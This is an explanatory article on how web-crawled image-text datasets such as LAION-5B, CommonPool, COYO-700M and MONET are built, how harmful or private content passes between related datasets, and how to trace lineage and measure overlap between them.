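# Shared Web Sources and Inherited Problems in Image-Text Datasets

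## How web crawls become image-text datasets

An image-text dataset is a large collection of pictures, each paired with text, usually the description attached to the picture on a web page. Developers use these datasets to train models that match pictures with words, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. OpenAI kept CLIP's training set of about 400 million pairs private, so other groups built open substitutes. The largest of these came from a single source, Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. They are still widely used. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) names the LAION family, which includes LAION-400M and LAION-5B, as the most common basis for reproducing CLIP.

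Because these datasets share a source, a problem found in one may also exist in others. In 2023, investigators found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reported credit card and passport numbers in DataComp CommonPool, a later dataset from the same archive. If an auditor finds a harmful, illegal or private image in dataset A, dataset B may contain the same image, a copy from another website, different images of the same kind, or none of these. Which of these is likely depends on how A and B were built.

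### From a web page to a row in a table

Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that a recent one was about 300 tebibytes and covered around 3 billion pages. Each snapshot includes metadata files that list, among other things, the image tags on each page. An image tag is the HTML that tells a browser where to fetch a picture. It can also carry alt text, a description that screen readers read aloud for people who cannot see the picture. Dataset builders scan the metadata files for image tags that have alt text, then copy the image link and the alt text. The alt text becomes the caption for the linked image, and the two form an image-text pair.

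Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that extraction drops the address of the page where the image appeared. The image link often leads to a content delivery network, a service that stores files for many websites, so a row in the finished dataset may give little idea of who published the picture or in what setting. The captions are also poor. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, cite research in which even reputable, busy websites had alt text for only about half their images. In their own early audit of LAION-400M, they found harmless pictures with obscene or offensive captions, which a search of the images alone would miss.

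The later steps are easiest to follow in CommonPool, because Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) published a count for every stage in *DataComp*. They extracted pairs from all the Common Crawl snapshots between 2014 and November 2022 and removed duplicates that shared both link and caption, which left about 88 billion candidates. They shuffled these and tried to download the images for about 40 billion. More than half of the downloads failed because of dead links, server throttling and other problems, leaving 16.8 billion pairs with an image. The other 48 billion candidates were left out at random before any download attempt, so a harmful image from the archive may be missing from CommonPool by chance.

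The next step was safety filtering, which relies on an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, a model that scores each image, typically between 0 and 1, for sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable material. The builder picks a threshold above which an image counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more unsafe images but also discards more safe ones. The classifier's recall is the share of unsafe images it catches, which builders can only estimate from a labelled sample at this scale. Gadre and colleagues discarded pairs whose image scored above 0.1. They applied the same threshold to captions, using Detoxify, a model that scores text in seven categories such as threats and obscenity. The filtering removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs and left 13.6 billion.

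They then removed near-copies of images in the benchmarks they planned to use for testing, since a model gets inflated scores on images it has trained on. That left 13.1 billion pairs, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random. CommonPool as released therefore contains about one in seven of the original candidates.

The builders of the LAION datasets added a much harsher cut, by CLIP score. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, *u*, and a caption into a list of the same length, *v*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

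u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and it is higher when picture and caption match better. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Card for COYO-700M*, give a sample row in which a photograph has the caption "A Pomsky dog sitting and smiling in field of orange flowers". The pair scores 0.43 under one version of CLIP and 0.35 under a larger version, so a threshold means little unless one knows which version produced the scores. For LAION-5B the threshold was 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest, and it removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs. The score measures fit and is silent on harm: an explicit photograph with an accurate caption can pass without difficulty.

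*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) uses the term "raw dataset" for the collection before CLIP filtering and "filtered dataset" for the pairs that remain afterward. CommonPool is a raw dataset, so anyone can study which of its pairs a given threshold would remove. Doing the same for LAION-5B would require repeating the extraction, because Schuhmann and colleagues did not save the raw data.

Datasets differ in how they deduplicate, or remove repeats. For CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues compared links and captions but not images, so the same picture with the same caption at two addresses stays in the dataset twice. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), LAION's announcement of the dataset of the same name, describes a check on the link alone. In either dataset, a picture hosted by ten websites can occupy ten rows, and deleting one row leaves the other nine in place.

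Recognising a picture whatever its address requires a hash, a short code computed from the picture. An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA256, depends on every byte of the file. Identical files give identical codes, but saving the picture again at another size or compression changes the code completely. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. The widely used pHash method shrinks the image to a small grey grid and records the coarse pattern of light and dark as 64 bits. A resized copy usually gives the same bits or differs in a few of them, so two pictures are compared by counting the bits that differ. Different pictures that look alike occasionally match.

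Byeon and colleagues used perceptual hashes to deduplicate COYO-700M, removing a pair only when hash and caption both repeated, and they publish the hash for every row. CommonPool comes with SHA256 hashes, which can't be matched against COYO-700M's because the two kinds of hash measure different things. The columns that Beaumont lists for LAION-5B include no image hash. Anyone who wants to compare these datasets without downloading images therefore has to work mainly with links and captions.

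### What the user downloads

The builders of these datasets publish a table of URLs, not the images themselves. Each row holds one pair's link, caption and metadata, such as the image's dimensions and CLIP score. To get the images, users run a download program, commonly img2dataset, which requests each link. Hong and colleagues observe that every user of CommonPool must therefore scrape the web again.

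The images a user gets depend on when they download the dataset. Lee and colleagues worked with the small version of CommonPool, a random subset of 12.8 million rows, and could still download images for 9.8 million, or 77%. A site owner can also put a different picture behind an old link. Two laboratories that downloaded the same dataset two years apart therefore hold different collections, and one may have an illegal file that the other never received. The SHA256 hashes let a CommonPool user detect that a file has changed, but not recover the original. CommonPool's download program also blurs the faces that a detection model found, but the user can turn this off. A claim that a dataset is clean can therefore refer to the table or to one particular download, and judging the claim requires knowing which.

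### Five datasets from one archive

The same procedure, with different settings, produced the five datasets in this table.

| Dataset | Released | Pairs | Common Crawl snapshots | How the builders selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | September 2021 | 414 million | 2014–2021 | CLIP score of at least 0.3 |
| LAION-5B | March 2022 | 5.85 billion | Years not given; filtering ran September 2021 to January 2022 | CLIP score of at least 0.28 (English) or 0.26 (other) |
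| COYO-700M | August 2022 | 747 million | October 2020 to August 2021 | English captions; rules on image size and wording; NSFW filters |
| CommonPool | April 2023 | 12.8 billion | 2014–2022 | NSFW filters; removal of test images; random draw |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | 1.4 billion | As CommonPool | English captions; top 30% by CLIP score; resemblance to ImageNet pictures |

Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose the threshold of 0.3 for *LAION-400M* after people had inspected samples. The crawl years for that dataset come from Birhane and colleagues. The LAION-5B datasheet gives only the months when the filtering ran and states that nobody can know for certain how far back the material goes. The release month of COYO-700M comes from a copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms.

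The datasets differ in their treatment of explicit images more than the table shows. The LAION teams tried to filter out illegal content but deliberately kept material that was only offensive or pornographic, adding a tag or score so that users could remove it. About 3% of images in LAION-5B carry the NSFW tag, and a user who doesn't filter by it keeps them all. For COYO-700M, Byeon and colleagues removed images that scored above 0.5 on either of two NSFW classifiers, along with captions that contained words from three lists of profanities. They started from about 10 billion pairs, and their filters together removed more than 90%, a similar share to LAION-5B's, although the filters were quite different. They supply CLIP scores as columns but list no CLIP threshold among their filters, so COYO-700M could include badly captioned images that the LAION threshold would have removed.

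Unlike the other datasets, DataComp-1B is a subset of an existing one, CommonPool, and involved no new collection from the web. Gadre and colleagues took pairs with English captions of a reasonable length, sorted the images into 100,000 groups by visual similarity, and kept the groups closest to images in ImageNet, a labelled photograph collection long used to test image classifiers. From these groups, they kept only pairs that were also in the top 30% of all of CommonPool by CLIP score. These filters were meant to improve accuracy. They added no further safety filter at this stage, so DataComp-1B's safety depends on what CommonPool's filters had caught.

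### How a problem passes from one dataset to another

An inherited problem is harmful, illegal or private content that a dataset has because of a parent dataset, a common source or a shared filter. How strong a conclusion we can draw depends on which of these causes is involved.

People make derived datasets by filtering, recaptioning or merging existing ones, and the results can inherit problems from their parents. If someone finds a scanned passport in DataComp-1B, for example, the same row must also be in the version of CommonPool from which it came. Finding a row in CommonPool is much weaker evidence that it is in DataComp-1B, since only about 11% of CommonPool's rows were selected, and the selection was far from random. Derived datasets can be harder to recognise when a team has written new captions for old images, but any problems in the images remain. LAION also made several subsets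 of LAION-5B, including one of 170 million high-resolution images and another of 120 million images that a model had rated as attractive. These subsets can still contain a bad link long after someone has removed it from LAION-5B.

Sibling datasets are extracted separately from the same crawl and inherit shared material from it. An image link that Common Crawl archived in early 2021 could have entered both COYO-700M and CommonPool without either team taking anything from the other. The CommonPool team considered every snapshot that the COYO team used, so most COYO pairs were presumably among its 88 billion candidates. But it tried to download only 40 billion of them, in random order, so any particular pair had less than an even chance of being tried, and dead links and filters reduced the odds of inclusion further. The same picture might still have entered from another address. According to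 Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's curators themselves acknowledge a substantial overlap with another dataset, LAION-5B. A problem found in one sibling is therefore a good reason to check the other, though it is poor evidence about any single image.

Filters trained on the same images can give two datasets the same problem even if the datasets have no images in common. Gadre and colleagues trained CommonPool's NSFW image classifier on the same roughly 682,000 images that LAION had assembled for its own classifier, so both classifiers could miss a kind of explicit picture that is rare in that set. LAION had gathered part of the set by searching LAION-400M for images close to certain keywords, so both classifiers also depend partly on an even older dataset. Someone who holds one dataset and learns of such a failure in another gains little by searching for the same files, and should look for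 other pictures of the kind that the classifier missed.

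## Tracing what a dataset was built from

Working out which of these routes a problem could have taken requires the dataset's family tree, a diagram with an arrow from each source to anything made from it. A branch is complete when it reaches the place where someone first collected the images, such as a range of Common Crawl snapshots or a photo-sharing site. Some branches can be traced only to a dead link or the word "web". These also belong on the diagram, marked as unknown, because the same problems could have entered through them.

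### How to draw the tree

The first place to look is the builders' paper, which usually has a table of sources and sometimes mentions sources they considered and rejected. The next is the datasheet, a questionnaire that builders fill in about their own dataset, often using the template that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). The most relevant answers cover how the builders acquired the data, over what period, whether they sampled it from a larger collection, and whether the dataset depends on outside resources.

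The dataset card, the description page beside the download, may be newer than the paper and may mention corrections or a withdrawal. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) also recommends searching data repositories and data journalism for earlier uses of a dataset. It advises reading the licence before downloading anything, because downloading can create legal liability, which is a serious risk if the dataset may contain CSAM. All the reading described so far can be done without downloading any images.

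The table's columns can then be used to check the documents. If there is a source column, its counts should match those in the paper. If there isn't, other columns may identify the parent dataset. COYO-700M, for instance, includes a perceptual hash and scores from two versions of CLIP, so an unattributed table with the same columns and values very likely descends from it. A large block of links to Flickr's servers suggests a parent built from Flickr.

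The same steps apply to each parent, and to each parent's parents. A useful record of each arrow includes the parent's version, the download date, the number of items before and after selection, and the selection rule. The date matters because datasets change while keeping the same name. LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a revision of LAION-5B with safety fixes, in 2024, so a team that "used LAION" may have started from either. Readers can use the counts and the rule to judge how much a finding about the parent implies about the child.

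### MONET's nine sources

Jasper Research released MONET, a dataset for training image generators, in May 2026. It is a good case to practise on because its builders documented it in detail. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe in *MONET* how they reduced 2.9 billion raw image-text pairs to 103.8 million. Six of their nine sources are existing datasets, and the other three are batches of pictures they generated with openly licensed models.

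| Source | Origin of the images | Images before selection | Images kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (the English part of LAION-5B) | Common Crawl | 2.1 billion | 46.3 million | 2.2% |
| COYO-700M | Common Crawl | 747 million | 18.5 million | 2.5% |
| Common-Catalog-CC-BY | Flickr, through YFCC100M | 14.6 million | 11.0 million | 75% |
| Megalith-10M | Flickr | 9.6 million | 8.0 million | 83% |
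| Conceptual-12M | "Web" | 11.0 million | 6.2 million | 56% |
| Diffusion-Aesthetic-4K | "Web" | 14,000 | 12,800 | 91% |
| Z-Image | Synthetic | 6.2 million | 5.9 million | 95% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Synthetic | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 98% |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | Synthetic | 3.6 million | 3.5 million | 97% |

LAION and COYO together supply 64.8 million of MONET's images, which make up 62% of the dataset and 72% of its non-synthetic part. But MONET contains only about one in 45 LAION images and one in 40 COYO images. A randomly chosen bad row in LAION-2B-en is therefore unlikely to be in MONET, while a bad row in Megalith-10M probably is.

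To build MONET, Aubin and colleagues first discarded images from its two largest sources, LAION and COYO, that had fewer than 512 × 512 pixels or scored below 5 on a model that rates visual appeal. These two rules left about 91 million of more than 2.8 billion images. A blurred phone picture of an identity card would probably have failed them, whereas a sharp, well-lit portrait that someone published without consent could easily have passed. The LAION and COYO images in MONET are therefore likely to look more professional than those an auditor would find in the full datasets.

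MONET's builders deliberately left out DataComp-1B because, they write, it heavily overlaps with LAION and COYO, though they give no figure for the overlap. They were avoiding redundancy, and the exclusion is not evidence about whether DataComp-1B is safe. MONET probably still contains many of the pictures in DataComp-1B, because it drew on LAION and COYO. Someone who finds a private photograph in DataComp-1B should therefore look for it in MONET too, even though neither dataset is listed as a source of the other. The builders also left out the non-English part of LAION-5B, so a picture that LAION lists only there could have reached MONET only through another source.

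Anyone can do much of this checking, because each MONET image has a tag for its source and most have their original link. About 13.3% of the images have no link, which is exactly the share of synthetic images. The share with no original caption, 18.3%, equals the combined share of Common-Catalog and Megalith, neither of which came with captions from the web (a model had captioned the first, and the second had no captions at all). These matches suggest that nearly every image from LAION and COYO still has its original link and alt text, so anyone can use either to look up the image in the parent dataset.

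The source tag can be incomplete, however, because Aubin and colleagues removed duplicates across the merged sources and kept one copy of each picture. The tag gives only the source of that copy, so an image tagged as COYO may also have been in LAION. Deleting every row with the LAION tag therefore does not remove every LAION image.

A team that says it trained on MONET also has to give the version to identify its data. Aubin and colleagues downloaded the parent datasets between 2022 and 2025, both before and after CSAM was discovered in LAION-5B, though they later kept only the LAION rows that are also in Re-LAION. Unlike the datasets in the previous section, MONET includes the image files, so a picture stays in the dataset when its website disappears. Jasper Research plans to remove pictures on request, but only from the latest version, and to leave older versions online.

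The synthetic images can also be traced back beyond Jasper's computers. Some of the prompts came from new captions that models had written for MONET's real images, which a language model then expanded under instructions to remove unsafe content. This process can carry over a photograph's subject matter, though not the photograph itself. Each image generator also had its own training images, which the table of sources covers only with the label "Synthetic".

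### How lineage gets lost

Replacing a picture's original caption can remove one of the easiest ways to recognise it. One MONET image is a textbook diagram whose original caption is a numbered figure title about the organs of a plant. One captioning model described it as a picture of a plant with a flower, roots, stems and leaves, and left the title out. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite quoted the title in full because it is printed at the top of the diagram. Of these two captions, a search for the textbook's wording would find only Gemini's. If the image were a photograph with no words in it, neither model would have had a title to quote. Aubin and colleagues kept the original captions where they had them and added up to four new ones. If a team keeps only the new captions and drops the links, its images become much harder to trace by text.

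Each merge shortens the record of where a dataset's contents came from. Common-Catalog is a selection of Flickr photographs from an older collection, YFCC100M, with captions generated by the BLIP2 model. In MONET's table of sources, YFCC100M appears only in a note. If another team merges MONET into a larger dataset and lists the source as "MONET", the new list won't name YFCC100M, COYO or LAION. A reader can still find them by going back one paper at a time, provided that every paper along the way names its sources.

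Often the documentation doesn't identify a specific source. For Conceptual-12M and Diffusion-Aesthetic-4K, the MONET table lists the origin of the images only as "Web", which leaves open whether they came from Common Crawl. The datasheet adds only that the first involved a crawl for images with alt text and that the second is a high-resolution set with captions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The next step is to check the two datasets' papers and, if they are no more specific, to compare the images directly with LAION's and COYO's.

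A dataset's name may give no sign of the dataset it was built from. SMFRD, for example, consists of photographs of faces with masks drawn on them, and its name doesn't show that its creators took the photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Reposting a dataset can also replace its true history with a false one. In a case from clinical research, Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* quotes a researcher who alleges that most of the papers using certain datasets misstated where the data came from. One paper acknowledged that the origin was unknown. A statement of origin in a paper that only uses a dataset is therefore weak evidence, and the creators' own account should take precedence.

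### Derivatives that outlive their parents

Long before LAION, researchers built new datasets from older ones, and nobody kept track of which came from which. The creators of Tiny Images, a large collection of very small labelled pictures, withdrew it in 2020 after *Large image datasets* (2020), by Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, criticised its offensive labels and lack of consent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard benchmarks that researchers had drawn from Tiny Images years earlier, stayed in use.

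The best measurements of this come from Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They listed 54 datasets for recognising faces and people, and chose to study LFW, the most cited, along with MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, the most cited of those their creators had withdrawn. They then listed derivatives of each, including trained models as well as datasets, and used the search engine Semantic Scholar to find papers that cited the originals or the derivatives. Peng recorded which dataset, if any, was used by each paper in a sample of 946.

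Researchers identified 35 derived datasets and six types of model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, for a total of 41 derivatives. About half made a new application possible, as SMFRD did for recognising masked faces. Seven added labels, including gender and race. Others only cleaned, cropped or aligned the pictures.

MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC disappeared from their official sites in April 2019. Peng and colleagues could still get the original MS-Celeb-1M from two public archives, along with five derived datasets that contained its images. Twenty GitHub repositories still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The researchers found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images, so a search for the original alone would have wrongly suggested that the images were gone.

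Researchers also kept using the data. In the sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times, mostly through the derivatives. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset, so the full numbers were probably several times higher. The sample could not cover companies that used the data without publishing.

The withdrawals took the documentation offline as well. One official page held only filler text and the other no longer loaded. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M, which prohibited redistribution, was no longer officially available. Only 3 of the 21 collections of models trained on the dataset repeated the licence's restriction to non-commercial research. Anyone tracing a dataset's sources should therefore save copies of the paper, card and licence at every step, since later readers may not be able to find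 them.

Tracing a dataset's ancestors is much easier than listing its descendants. Peng and colleagues kept finding derivatives missing from their own list, and they knew of no systematic way to find them all. Narayanan later wrote in *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that creators had withdrawn prominent datasets without any way to notify people who had downloaded them. He suggested giving each dataset a permanent identifier for papers to cite. Without one, a list of known descendants gives only a minimum count.

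### What disclosure laws add

Commercial models often have no public paper or datasheet that lists their training data. Two laws now require developers to publish some of that information, but neither requires the publisher of a dataset such as MONET to trace the dataset's sources.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's preamble suggests naming the main data collections and describing the rest in prose. A summary that names LAION-5B would link the model to that dataset, but a general description would not show which version the provider used or whether it included a particular photograph.

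The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It is uncertain how hard the Commission will press for detailed summaries. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

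Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve required topics. The most useful for tracing are the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the period of collection, any cleaning, and the date when the developer first used the data. The law has no exemption for small companies or downloadable models, and it also applies to people who substantially modify a system, so a small firm that retrains an open image generator and offers it to the public must publish a summary.

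AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) points out that it does not prescribe a format either. The law sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law. The disclosures so far are vague. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and dates the start of collection to around 2018. It divides the data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, so a reader could not trace any of it to a named dataset.

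The developer xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. The company says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, so the duty remains in force. If California wins by arguing that the law requires little detail, developers may feel safe continuing to publish broad categories.

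### When a developer names no sources

If a commercial developer does not name its training datasets, users cannot rule out any particular one. The developer may have used LAION-5B without mentioning it, or collected the same images with its own crawler. It may also have started from someone else's model that had already been trained on the relevant dataset. Peng and colleagues found online discussions in which people described commercial use of models trained on non-commercial datasets as routine, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

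Broad descriptions of a dataset's sources allow some conclusions. A developer that reports using public internet data from 2018 onward drew on much of the same web that Common Crawl archived in those years. It could have collected the same kinds of private or illegal images, so it is reasonable to ask how the developer checked for them. Such a description cannot show that a particular image was in the training set. Collection dates can occasionally rule out one way an image could have entered a dataset. If a picture went offline in 2016, a crawler that started in 2018 could not have fetched it from that address, although an older dataset could still have supplied it.

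The fact that a closed dataset has few known problems is poor evidence that it is clean. Prabhu and Birhane made a related point about ImageNet, which had faults but which outsiders could examine, unlike less open datasets. Auditors have found illegal and private images in LAION-5B and CommonPool partly because they could examine those datasets.

Even an itemised disclosure may be incomplete. In a copyright case, Meta listed nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material for its AI tool. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

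A customer can learn more by asking a developer narrow questions than by making a general request for sources. For example, the customer can ask whether any stage of training, including that of a model the developer started from, used LAION-5B, COYO-700M, CommonPool or anything made from them, and if so, which version and when the developer downloaded it. A written "no" is a definite claim that the customer can check or hold the developer to. If the developer declines to answer, that part of the data's origin remains unknown, and any claim that the training data is clean rests on the developer's word.

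## Measuring how much two datasets share

A family tree can show that two datasets probably have images in common, but it can't show how many. To count them, an analyst needs a rule for deciding when an item in one dataset matches an item in the other. The rule might compare links, files or the pictures themselves, and each choice gives a different count.

### Four ways to match items

Besides links and the two kinds of hash, an analyst can use a copy-detection embedding. This is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and an edited copy of the picture gets a similar list.

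| Method | What it finds | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Rows with the same link | The same picture at another address | Needs only the two tables |
| Exact hash | Identical files at any address | Copies that someone resized or saved again | Published hashes or every file; 32 bytes per image for SHA256 |
| Perceptual hash | Resized and recompressed copies | Flips, crops and strong colour changes | Published hashes of the same kind or every image; 8 bytes per image |
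| Copy-detection embedding | Most edited copies, including many flips and crops | Some heavily altered copies | Every image and a lot of computing; about 2 kilobytes per image |

Comparing links takes by far the least work, but one picture often has several addresses. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found copies of the same image at different addresses even among the 25 most repeated links in LAION-2B-en. Large sites can also serve their images from several host names, as Lee and colleagues point out about Pinterest. An analyst may therefore need to simplify the links before comparing them.

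Comparing links can also produce worthless matches. The most common "link" in LAION-2B-en is the word "UNLIKELY", which appears in 33,142 rows and is probably a parsing error. The second most common leads to an all-white image from a website for computer drivers and appears in 27,162 rows. Analysts should remove such entries before counting matches.

The same link can lead to different pictures at different times, since a site can replace the file. Schuhmann and colleagues list each image's width and height in LAION-5B, and CommonPool has the same columns. If the link matches but the dimensions differ, the two teams may have downloaded different pictures.

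Captions are of little help in measuring how much two datasets share. About 1.25 billion captions in LAION-2B-en, or 54%, are duplicates, so two rows with the same caption may well have different images. Different captions don't rule out a match either, because two pages can describe the same image differently. CommonPool's row identifiers combine the link and the caption, so comparing identifiers would miss an image whose caption had changed.

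An exact hash finds a file that has moved to a new address, and false matches are rare enough to ignore, but missed matches are common. CommonPool's download program shrinks large images to at most 512 pixels on the longer side and by default blurs faces, so a hash of the saved copy won't match a hash of the website's file. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / mlfoundations/datacomp issues and pull requests* lists a user's report that 14% of CommonPool's published SHA256 hashes did not match. Some sites also recompress their images occasionally, which changes the hash but not the visible picture.

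Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image. When Aubin and colleagues used them for MONET, images whose hashes differed by two bits were visually indistinguishable copies, and at four bits the method still found copies that differed slightly in resolution or colour.

The same method also matched unrelated pictures with similar layouts, even at a difference of one bit. One false group contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. Another contained a shoe and a memory card, each on a white background. Online shops use many pictures like these, so false matches could inflate the measured overlap between two web datasets.

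Some false matches would occur by chance alone. Suppose an analyst compares 5.8 billion images with 1.4 billion others and accepts differences of up to four bits. There are 2⁶⁴ possible codes, and 679,121 of them are within four bits of any given code. If images were spread evenly over the codes, the expected number of accidental matches would be

5.8 billion × 1.4 billion × 679,121 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 300,000.

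That number would hardly matter if the datasets shared hundreds of millions of images, but it would far exceed a true overlap of a few thousand. The real number would be higher because images are not spread evenly.

Copy-detection embeddings can find edited copies that perceptual hashes miss. Aubin and colleagues used SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), which turns each image into an embedding of 512 numbers. They compared each image with its 64 nearest neighbours and treated a pair as copies if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.75. SSCD's developers had found that 90% of the pairs flagged at that threshold in a test collection were true copies.

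SSCD is not very sensitive to text inside an image. It scored two bar charts with the same template but entirely different data at 0.92, although their perceptual hashes differed by 20 bits. Scanned documents could cause the same error. Two people's identity cards share a template, so an analyst relying on SSCD might mistake one for a copy of the other.

CommonPool includes CLIP embeddings for every image, which saves computing new ones, but they are poor at detecting copies. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so it gives similar embeddings to two different photographs of the same subject. Gadre and colleagues compared CLIP with a specialised copy-detection model, setting the thresholds so that both had a precision of 0.9. The specialised model found 80% of the copies and CLIP found 2%. An analyst who found few matches with CLIP would therefore learn almost nothing about the overlap.

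The better results take a lot of computing and storage. Deduplication took 2–3% of the 175,000 GPU-hours Jasper Research used for MONET, or roughly 3,500 to 5,300 hours, for a pool of about 119 million images. LAION-5B has about 50 times as many images, and its SSCD numbers would fill about 12 terabytes, compared with 47 gigabytes for its perceptual hashes. MONET is much easier to search because Jasper has published the dataset's SSCD numbers and an index for finding close matches.

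The published hashes of CommonPool and COYO-700M are incompatible, but an analyst can download a sample of CommonPool's images, compute COYO's type of hash for them, and look these up in COYO's table. The analyst must compute the hashes exactly as COYO did, because programs that compute a "perceptual hash" can differ in how they shrink the image or order the bits. The analyst can check for a mismatch by hashing a few harmless COYO images and comparing the results with the published values.

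### Turning matches into percentages

Let |A| and |B| be the numbers of distinct items in two datasets, and |A ∩ B| the number that are in both. Containment is the share of one dataset's items that are also in the other:

containment of B in A = |A ∩ B| / |B|

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard similarity compares the shared items with all the distinct items in the two datasets together:

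Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

As an invented example, suppose dataset A has 5.8 billion items, dataset B has 1.4 billion, and 0.7 billion are in both. The containment of B in A is 0.7 / 1.4, or 50%. The containment of A in B is 0.7 / 5.8, or 12%. The two datasets together have 6.5 billion distinct items, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.7 / 6.5, or 11%.

All three percentages describe the same 0.7 billion items but measure different things. A private photograph found in B has about a 50% chance of also being in A, while one found in A has only a 12% chance of also being in B. Both figures assume that private photographs are shared at the same rate as other images, which may be false if one team filtered them more strictly. A claim that two datasets "overlap by 50%" is of little use unless it specifies 50% of which dataset.

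Jaccard similarity is especially easy to misread when the datasets differ in size. All 1.4 billion pairs in DataComp-1B came from CommonPool's 12.8 billion, so DataComp-1B's containment in CommonPool is 100%. But their Jaccard similarity is 1.4 / 12.8, or 11%, the same as in the invented example, where half of B was missing from A. The two containments are more useful for tracing inherited problems.

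The result also depends on whether an "item" is a row, a link or a picture. If one picture appears in ten rows of A and one row of B, the datasets share one picture, but ten of A's rows have a match and only one of B's does. Such repeats are common. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B. An analyst should remove repeats within each dataset before using the formulas, or report the share of matching rows separately for each dataset.

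### Estimating containment from a sample

Nobody needs to compare every item to get a useful estimate. To estimate the containment of B in A, an analyst can draw n items at random from B and look up each one in the whole of A. If a share p of the sample has a match, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If 500 of 1,000 sampled items had a match, for example, the estimate would be 50%, with an interval from about 47% to 53%. The size of B makes almost no difference, so 1,000 items would be about as informative for a dataset ten times larger. The formula works poorly when there are very few matches, and with none it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, another standard formula, is a better choice in such cases.

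Sampling the smaller dataset is usually better. In the invented example, the interval of 47–53% for B means the datasets share about 0.66 to 0.74 billion items. Dividing by A's 5.8 billion items gives a containment of A in B between 11.3% and 12.8%. A sample of 1,000 items from A would have given a wider interval, from about 10% to 14%.

Comparing a random sample of one dataset with a random sample of the other is a serious mistake because it greatly underestimates the overlap. Suppose an analyst takes 1% of A and 1% of B. The sample from B has 14 million items, and 7 million of them are also somewhere in A. But only 1% of those 7 million will be in the sample from A, so the analyst finds 70,000 matches and concludes that the containment is 0.5% instead of 50%.

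If A is too large to search in full, the analyst can sample both datasets by the same rule, such as hashing every link and keeping only those whose hash ends in two zeros. A link that is in both datasets then enters both samples or neither, so the share of matches stays correct on average.

The confidence interval covers only sampling error, not errors in matching. If a method finds 80% of true copies and makes no false matches, an observed containment of 40% implies a true value of 50%. False matches raise the observed containment. An analyst can measure how many copies the method misses by making altered copies of known images and checking how many it finds, and can measure false matches by inspecting some of the matches it reports.

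Missing images add further uncertainty to any method that needs the pictures. Over 21% of the CommonPool links that Hong and colleagues sampled could no longer be downloaded. Suppose 210 images in a sample of 1,000 are unavailable and 395 of the other 790 have a match. The containment is 50% among the available images, but for the whole sample it could be from 39.5%, if none of the missing images had a match, to 60.5%, if all of them did. Comparing links avoids this problem because a dead link still has its row in the table.

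### MONET's duplicate counts

Few teams have published counts of the duplicates among several large image datasets, but Aubin and colleagues did so for MONET. They first compared links and perceptual hashes within each of their nine sources and removed about 19.7 million duplicates. After merging the sources and applying safety filters, they used the same two methods on the combined pool and removed another 1.94 million. They then used SSCD to find 5.22 million near-duplicates that hashing had missed.

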